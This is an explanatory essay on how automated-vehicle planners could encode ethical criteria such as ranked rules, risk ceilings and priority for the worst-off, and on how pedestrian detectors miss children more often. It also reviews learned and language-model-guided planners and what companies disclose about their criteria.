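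Veer and colleagues prove that this works for any number of rules, but the weights grow exponentially with the number of rules. With 19 rules, the top rule's weight is about 576,000. With 200, it would be about 4 × 10⁶⁰, and ordinary 16-digit arithmetic would round away the lowest rules. For planning, they also replace the step function with a smooth curve, which makes the guarantee approximate.

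Treating rules as pass or fail ignores part of what a duty requires. Suppose two trajectories both exceed the ceiling on the cyclist's risk and meet all the other rules. They rank equally, so the car chooses between them by average margin, and a more comfortable ride can make up for more danger to her. The ranking was meant to prevent that trade, but it cannot do so when both trajectories break the same rule.

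### Where the rewriting fails

If a ranking applies to quantities that can take any value, no single score may represent it at all. The economist Gérard Debreu used lexicographic order as an example of this in 1954. Suppose a planner minimises the cyclist's risk first and delay second, and both vary continuously. A score for this ranking would have to work as follows:

1. For each level of risk, compare a trajectory with 10 seconds of delay and one with 20. The second must cost more, so there is a gap between their costs.
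2. The gaps for different levels of risk cannot overlap, because both trajectories at the lower risk must cost less than both at the higher risk.
3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, and since the gaps don't overlap, each contains a different one.
4. The fractions can be arranged in an endless list, but the levels of risk cannot, because there are too many of them. There are not enough fractions to go round, so no such score exists.

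This disproves the claim that every ranking can be written as a cost function, but it hardly restricts engineers, because computers store numbers to a limited precision and so the set of possible values is finite. In practice, the difficulty is that finer measurements need larger weights. If the planner measures risk in steps of 0.001 millionths and the lower criteria can differ by 100, the weight per millionth of risk must exceed 100,000. Few people would miss a perfectly strict ranking anyway, since it lets a tiny difference in risk override any difference in the lower criteria.

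A single total can also mishandle duties about what a particular vehicle does. Suppose two other cars are about to mount the pavement, each endangering a pedestrian, and an automated car can block them only by mounting the pavement and endangering a third. If the total goes up by 1 each time any car endangers someone on the pavement, it will be 1 if the automated car blocks the others and 2 if it doesn't, so a car that minimises the total will mount the pavement. But the duty was that this car must not endanger people on the pavement, and preventing other cars from doing so does not excuse breaking it.

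The designer can respond by counting only this car's own breaches. The car might then endanger one pedestrian now to avoid endangering two later, so the score would have to count only what the car is doing now. With enough such restrictions, the manoeuvre with the best score will probably be the one the duty requires. But this concedes the point about duties, because the score no longer measures harm that everyone has a reason to reduce. Each car has its own score, which changes from moment to moment, so the designer can no longer justify minimising it by arguing that a lower total is better for people in general.

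### What the added criteria cost

Limits on a total also have drawbacks, which depend on what the car gives up to obey them. Besides the helmet case, Goodall describes a car that follows Gerdes and Thornton's ordered rules. When braking would lead to a mild crash, this car may instead risk a severe one by accelerating for a 1 per cent chance of missing another vehicle. If the severe crash does a harm of 0.8 and the mild one 0.1, accelerating has an expected harm of 0.792, compared with 0.1 for braking.

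| Added criterion | What the car does | Effect on harm or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 8 millionths each, everyday case | Waits instead of passing closely | Total risk falls from 12 to 3 millionths, for 20 seconds' delay |
| Lowest risk for the worst-off person, emergency | Swerves instead of braking | Total risk rises from 12 to 14 thousandths |
| Ignoring helmets | Picks a rider at random | Expected harm rises from 0.4 to 0.5 |
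| Avoiding any collision, however mild | Accelerates instead of braking | Expected harm rises from 0.1 to 0.792 |

The ceiling only delays the passenger, but in the emergency, swerving to protect the worst-off person puts others at greater risk. The swerve cuts the cyclist's risk by 8 thousandths but adds 5 thousandths each to the passenger's and the oncoming driver's, raising total risk by one sixth. The increase may be smaller across many kinds of scene. In Geisslinger's simulations, the mixture of principles led to only about 2 per cent more harm than minimising total risk, a difference that could be due to chance.

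Valuing equality can also lead to levelling down, as when it made a planner prefer a second way of swerving that raised the cyclist's risk from 2 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000 and helped nobody. A supporter of equality can reply that it is only one value among several and give it less weight. But the objection is that greater equality has no value at all in this case, so giving it less weight doesn't answer the objection.

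The philosopher Derek Parfit described an alternative, prioritising people who are badly off without giving weight to inequality itself. A planner can do this by making the penalty for each person's risk rise faster than the risk. Goodall suggests something similar, with the value of a life rising steeply as death becomes more likely. Squaring each risk in the emergency gives totals of 102 for braking and 76 for swerving, so the car swerves to protect the cyclist. The second way of swerving totals 108, so the car would not choose it. Levelling down can never improve the total, because any added risk raises it.

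Someone who cares only about outcomes could accept this formula. Krügel and Uhl note that a utilitarian need not prefer a one-half chance of one death to a one-third chance of two, although the first has the lower expected number of deaths. But the result depends on the power to which each risk is raised. The car still brakes at 1.4 but swerves at 1.5.

Squaring the risks also still lets the planner put one person in more danger to save more people time, though the danger it accepts grows more slowly as their number rises. If the planner squares each risk in the everyday case, keeps the same penalty for delay and cannot pass widely, the cyclist's risk can reach 3.6 millionths with one passenger before the car waits. It can reach 6.6 millionths with four passengers and almost 32 with a hundred. A designer who wants a firm limit on the cyclist's risk still has to add a ceiling.

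## Whether a working vehicle can apply these criteria

A ceiling of 8 millionths protects the cyclist only if the car can estimate her risk well enough to detect when a manoeuvre exceeds it. The other criteria also depend on estimates, and the car has to make them all many times a second from sensor data. Making these estimates accurate is harder than calculating with them quickly. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built evaluates thousands of possible behaviours in a fraction of a second, according to the Technical University of Munich's press release *Autonomous driving*.

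### What each criterion needs to know

| Criterion | What the car must know | Where it may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | Chance and severity of each collision, and how many people are in each vehicle | It often cannot see who is inside |
| Ordered rules against collisions | Whether an object is a person, a vehicle or something else | Small, distant or partly hidden people |
| Minimum distances | Positions, speeds and braking limits | Road users who break the assumptions |
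| Fair shares of risk | A separate risk for each person | Errors that are larger for some people than for others |
| Responsibility | Who broke a rule, and whether they could have foreseen the danger | Knowledge and intentions |
| Priority by age | Everyone's age | Sensors give no reliable estimate |
| Braking in lane | Whether something is in the way, and what is behind | False alarms |

Hölzer writes that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status. A planner therefore cannot yet rank people by age, but this matters little because the German rules forbid such ranking.

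He adds that the systems cannot always tell how many people are involved. This is more serious, because a car needs that number to minimise total harm. Suppose the oncoming vehicle in the worked emergency is an empty driverless taxi. The total harm is then 11 thousandths for braking and 8 for swerving, so a car that minimises total harm should swerve. If it assumes that every vehicle holds one person, it brakes instead. The same assumption doesn't change the choice when the oncoming car holds two people, because the totals are then 13 for braking and 20 for swerving, and the car brakes either way.

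### How wrong an estimate can be

The car in the emergency would swerve towards the oncoming driver if it overestimated either the cyclist's chance of being hit or her likely injury by more than a fifth, because swerving would then have the lower total. This would happen if it put the chance at more than 2.4 per cent instead of 2, or rated the injury at more than 0.6 instead of 0.5.

Suppose the true chance is 2 per cent and the car's estimates scatter around it in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The estimate would then exceed 2.4 per cent, and the car would swerve, in about 21 per cent of physically identical emergencies.

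These mistakes matter little to someone who cares only about total harm. Each one adds 2 thousandths of a unit of harm, so over a thousand emergencies they add about 0.4 units to the 12 that braking would cause. Errors reverse a verdict most easily when the options are nearly equal, which is when the wrong choice adds least harm. But each mistaken swerve raises the oncoming driver's risk from 1 thousandth to 6 thousandths. If he has a claim not to have the danger turned on him, a mistaken swerve in a fifth of these emergencies is a lot.

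Other criteria tolerate larger errors. Under a rule that puts the cyclist's safety first, the car compares a 2 per cent chance of hitting her with a 0.4 per cent chance, so it would have to misjudge one of them by a factor of five to choose differently. A rule to brake in lane uses none of these estimates. Some of this stability comes from leaving out things that matter, as the empty taxi shows, so it is only a limited argument for simple rules.

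### Whom the detectors miss

A detector has to find a person before the planner can work out that person's risk. Pedestrian detectors are neural networks that draw a box around each person they find in a camera image and give each box a confidence score. Researchers measure a detector's miss rate, which is the share of people for whom it draws no box that fits.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Annotators had labelled 19,524 of the pedestrians as adults and 591 as children.

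| Average miss rate | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| Night | 37.7% | 63.2% |
| All images | 23.8% | 43.9% |

Detectors missed a significantly larger share of children than of adults in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. More accurate detectors missed fewer people of every age, but they still missed children more often than adults. Cascade R-CNN, one of the two best, missed 5 per cent of adults and 27 per cent of children. This is probably because a child fills fewer pixels. The night figures are less certain because the one dataset made up entirely of night images contains only 68 children.

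The detectors missed men and women about equally often by day. At night they missed 36.6 per cent of women and 33.2 per cent of men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors.

The evidence on skin tone is mixed. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) found that several detectors did worse on pedestrians with darker skin. Li and colleagues found almost no difference on average (the detectors missed 30.2 per cent of lighter-skinned and 29.7 per cent of darker-skinned people), though three detectors did significantly worse on people with lighter skin. An earlier version of their paper had reported more risk for dark-skinned people, and King's College London's headline, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, still repeats that result.

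Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, show how such reversals can happen. Their detector found lighter-skinned people more reliably across a large set of photographs. When they kept only the photographs in which everybody had the same skin tone, the detector did better on darker skin by three of four measures. In a driving simulator, where they could compare similarly dressed figures, skin tone made little difference. An average from one collection of images is weak evidence about another, so a fleet operator would have to test its own detector on its own streets.

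Body size did affect detection in the simulator. The detector found children less reliably than adults, although the gap disappeared close to the vehicle. Equal detection at short range is reassuring for a car moving at walking pace, but less so for one that needs 25 metres to stop.

Posture also affects detection. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The detectors more often missed people who were seen from the side, had their legs parallel or had straight elbows. The side view is the most worrying, because people crossing the road are usually side-on to an approaching car. Hiding the legs, as parked cars do, also raised the miss rate more than hiding the head.

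In the same study, the share of pedestrians missed depended heavily on how confident a detector had to be before its boxes counted. One detector, ALFNet, missed 7 per cent of pedestrians when the researchers accepted every box, but 61 per cent when they accepted only boxes with a confidence of at least 75 per cent. With a low threshold, a detector finds more people but also raises more false alarms, which make the car brake unnecessarily and endanger the driver behind. Whoever sets the threshold is trading the safety of pedestrians against that of drivers behind, in a part of the software where few people would look for an ethical choice.

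These figures come from tests of research detectors on single camera images, not from cars on the road. Many automated vehicles also use lidar and radar, and all of them take repeated readings of the same person. Jie Zhang, who worked on the study by Li and colleagues, told King's College London that manufacturers do not release details of their detection software, but she was "quite sure" that they run into the same bias because they usually build on the same open-source systems. Her inference is a good reason to ask manufacturers for miss rates by age, but it does not establish what those rates are.

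### A fair rule applied to unequal detections

A planner that applies the same rule to everyone can still protect some people less if its detector is less confident that they are there. Suppose the car in the everyday case multiplies each person's risk by the detector's confidence that the person is there, and a close pass exposes the cyclist to a risk of 10 millionths. If the cyclist is an adult detected with 95 per cent confidence, the risk counts as 9.5 millionths, which exceeds the ceiling of 8, so the car waits. If the cyclist is a child detected with 60 per cent confidence, the risk counts as 6, and the car squeezes past. An auditor who read only the planner's code would miss this difference, because the code does not mention age.

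Late detection has a similar effect on the braking default. A car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs 6.3 metres to stop. It stops in time if it detects an adult 10 metres ahead, but if it detects a child half a second later, with 5 metres left, it hits the child at about 4.5 m/s.

Ordered rules can fail when a vehicle misclassifies what it detects, even if the order is right. Pathiraja and colleagues recall the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle's software classified a person first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. Under Gerdes and Thornton's three rules, that person would have started in the lowest category and moved up as the car approached.

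Hölzer attributes unequal treatment to the physical limits of sensors, training data that may contain too few people of some kinds, and engineers who may optimise and test a detector only on its average performance. Fixing the last two requires labels. To find out whether a detector misses children, for example, engineers have to mark which people in the test images are children. This labelling does not conflict with the ban on distinguishing people by age in a crash, because the car need not use the labels when it drives.

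Physical limits remain, and Hölzer wants policymakers to decide how much unequal treatment to accept. A planner can make up for some of it by slowing the car at night or when passing parked cars that could hide a child. This delays passengers, so it again involves a trade-off between delay and danger, here the danger to people the car has not detected.

### Learning an ethical cost

The planners of Geisslinger and others calculate and compare risks while the vehicle is driving. A learned planner may instead use the ethical criterion only during training. *Learning to Drive Ethically* tests this approach with reinforcement learning on recorded traffic.

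The planner has two levels. A neural network with a memory of recent moments chooses a target speed, a target position across the road and a time of up to two seconds to reach them. Conventional software then draws a smooth path to that target and steers along it. The network receives rewards for progress and for keeping to a desired speed. Arriving adds 25 points, hitting a vehicle subtracts 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist subtracts 15.

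Risk enters separately, as a cost. In the ethical mode, the cost combines three of Geisslinger's terms: average risk, inequality of risk and the worst possible harm. In the selfish mode, it counts only the risk to the car itself. Training seeks the most reward while keeping the expected cost of a drive below a limit, and does so by maximising

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

The multiplier λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, when the cost is below it. Engineers therefore choose how much risk to allow, and training finds the weight needed to meet that limit. If they put the cost directly into the reward instead, they have to guess the weight themselves.

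Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the researchers made the network replay the moments it could learn most from, including those where its cost estimate had been wrong. They trained it on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's public dataset and tested it on 75 others. The table gives average calculated risks with the strictest cost limit, 0.6, which does not apply to the first three rows.

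| Version | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Selfish cost in the reward | 0.164 | 0.040 |
| Ethical cost in the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Selfish cost with a limit | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical cost with a limit | 0.071 | 0.029 |

As in Geisslinger's simulations, most of the improvement comes from counting risk at all. Even the selfish version with a limit exposes other people to a quarter as much risk as the version without a risk cost, probably because a car that avoids danger to itself also keeps away from others. Counting everyone's risk lowers the risk to other people further, from 0.099 to 0.071, but the spread between scenarios around each average is more than twice this difference. The study has no version that minimises only average risk, so it cannot show whether the two fairness terms made any difference.

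The ethical version was also safer for its own passengers than the selfish one at two of the three limits the researchers tried. They present this as a benefit of cooperative driving. At the loosest limit, the selfish version had the lower risk to itself (0.025 against 0.031).

The limit did not produce the improvement by itself. Without the extra replay of informative moments, the ethical version with a limit exposed others to a risk of 0.165, about the same as the version with ethics in the reward. With a network that lacked the memory, the risk was 0.213, higher than the 0.158 of its selfish counterpart. The same ethical cost can therefore lead to quite different driving, depending on training choices that have no ethical content.

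One test scenario closely resembles the worked case. A cyclist rides ahead on a two-lane road, with a traffic jam in the oncoming lane. The version without a risk cost and some of the weaker versions tried to overtake and left the cyclist very little room. The full ethical version stayed behind the cyclist, although its cost function gave cyclists no extra weight. This result is promising, but it comes from a single scenario.

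The study assumes that perception works. The network receives the exact positions and speeds of nearby road users, and the risk calculation during training starts from the actual paths of pedestrians and cyclists, with some random error added. The study therefore shows that a network can learn to act on good risk information. The training does not address cases where the detector misses someone, such as a child.

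### Reasons stated in words

Another approach uses a general-purpose language model to guide the car's decisions, in the hope that it has learned common sense about traffic. The model can also generate a reason for a manoeuvre, for example that the car is waiting because the cyclist looks unsteady. Such reasons seem to provide the plain-language explanations that Goodall wanted in his third phase, but a reason is useful to an investigator only if it governs the manoeuvre. One way to test whether it does is to edit the reason, leave the scene unchanged and see whether the car takes a different path.

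Some results in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bear on that test, although the paper did not run it. The researchers showed four models road images and asked whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether the car had to stop for the crossing to be safe. For each model, they kept the images for which it answered yes to both questions, and asked it separately whether the car should stop. A model that acted on its own assessment would nearly always say yes. The typical rate of yes answers ranged from 1 per cent for the lowest model to 30 per cent for the highest.

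These were one-word answers to separate questions. A model that is trained for driving and writes out its reasoning before choosing a path may well be more consistent. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that describes a danger correctly will also respond to it.

The researchers also tested whether irrelevant traits affect the decision. They wrote 3,157 descriptions of real scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, then added a sentence about the pedestrian, changing nothing else. One small model, Qwen-3, stopped 92 per cent of the time when the description gave no gender, 61 per cent when the pedestrian was described as female, and 10 per cent when the pedestrian was described as paralysed. Llama 3.1 stopped at least 95 per cent of the time for pedestrians with any of the disabilities tested, and GPT-4o showed only small differences, some of them half a percentage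 point.

The models were given text descriptions instead of camera input, and they were general models, not the software of any car on sale. The variation between them suggests that an engineer could choose one with little bias of this kind. Withholding descriptions of the person's traits also helps, since on average the models stopped more readily without them. This takes some care, because when the researchers had a model describe the original scenes, its descriptions included the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being asked for it.

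### Rewards in training and checks on the road

A reward influences which trajectories a planner tends to propose during driving, while a check tests each trajectory before the car drives it. If a learned planner proposes the close pass in the worked case, a separate program can calculate the cyclist's risk, find that it exceeds 8 millionths and reject the trajectory. An engineer can read that program and change the limit without retraining the planner. The program applies the same limit even if the planner gives an excellent reason for the pass in words.

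The cost limit in *Learning to Drive Ethically* offers no such protection, because it applies to an average. Nine drives with a cost of 0.2 and one with a cost of 4.2 average exactly 0.6. The low costs of the first nine drives do not protect a person who meets the car on the tenth. However, training can teach a car to hang back early, before any single trajectory breaks a rule.

A check needs an alternative to use when it rejects a trajectory. Suppose the planner produces ten trajectories a second and 2 per cent of them break the ceiling. The check then intervenes every five seconds on average. If it can only respond by braking, the car will brake too often for its passengers and the drivers behind to accept. Training therefore has to make violations rare before a check becomes practical, and training and checking work better together than either does alone. Waymo's design has a separate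 checking layer, so it can use both.

Both the planner and the check can miss some unfairness. Unless the check has its own sensors or detectors, it relies on the same detections as the planner, so it will approve a path towards an undetected child. It also evaluates one trajectory at a time, so it cannot detect small shifts of risk that a fleet repeats over many trips.

### What companies disclose

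Outsiders know little about which criteria commercial planners use. Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, looked for them in company reports. They found 86 usable business and technical documents from 29 of the 66 companies that had permits to test automated vehicles in California in June 2020. They searched the documents for 21 ethical issues, first by reading and then with software.

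In the documents, the companies prioritised safety and cybersecurity, and accepted that automated vehicles would not eliminate accidents. Some documents alluded to extreme situations, but none addressed a dilemma like the trolley problem, which appeared in more than half of the 238 academic papers that the researchers reviewed. The companies seemed to aim to minimise their risk of liability by relying on traffic rules, collision avoidance and quick investigation of crashes. As the researchers point out, companies write such reports for investors, customers and regulators, so engineers may have discussed dilemmas that the reports leave out.

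Those documents date from before driverless taxis became a large business. Waymo now publishes detailed crash figures, which show how often its taxis crash but not how the planner chose between two people's safety. To judge that, an outsider would need to know, for example, what limits its checking layer enforces and how often its detectors miss children. The safety cases required by the new UN rules may give officials more of this information, but that would not make it public.

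Some people in the industry think there is nothing to disclose. *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, an August 2026 article on the French motoring site Caradisiac, reports the view of David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo. He calls the trolley problem a myth for driverless cars because, in theory, they could not get into a situation where they are unable to prevent the accident. The article itself sounds doubtful.

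Twohig is right that careful driving prevents most dilemmas, but Goodall's example of the lorry behind a car at a red light shows that it doesn't prevent all of them. Even if it did, disclosure would still be useful for ordinary choices, such as how much room the car leaves a cyclist.

### From publications to the road

A 2023 literature review by Poszler and colleagues, quoted by Hölzer, found that most academic publications on ethical theories for self-driving vehicles did not mention technical implementation, and that this had been true since the first such publication in 2014. Poszler's dissertation, *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024), includes the review, proposes a decision model and lists value-laden terms that still need a technical definition. Engineers cannot program terms such as "acceptable risk" or "vulnerable" without such definitions.

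Few existing planners have been tested on real roads. Thornton's test on an obstructed road is evidence that a planner with ethical constraints can control a real car in a simple scene. The Munich planner had run only in simulation when the university announced it, and the university promised in its press release to road-test it with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

A test of that kind can show whether the software copes with noisy sensors, reacts in time and drives in a way that other people will tolerate. It can hardly show whether the car shares risk fairly, since the difference between Geisslinger's selfish and mixed planners appeared only over many scenarios. Crashes are also too rare to count. At the injury-crash rate of Waymo's taxis, one research car driving 20,000 miles a year would be in such a crash about once every 75 years. Researchers could instead measure how much room the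 car leaves cyclists of different sizes, by day and at night, and compare that with the risks its planner calculated.
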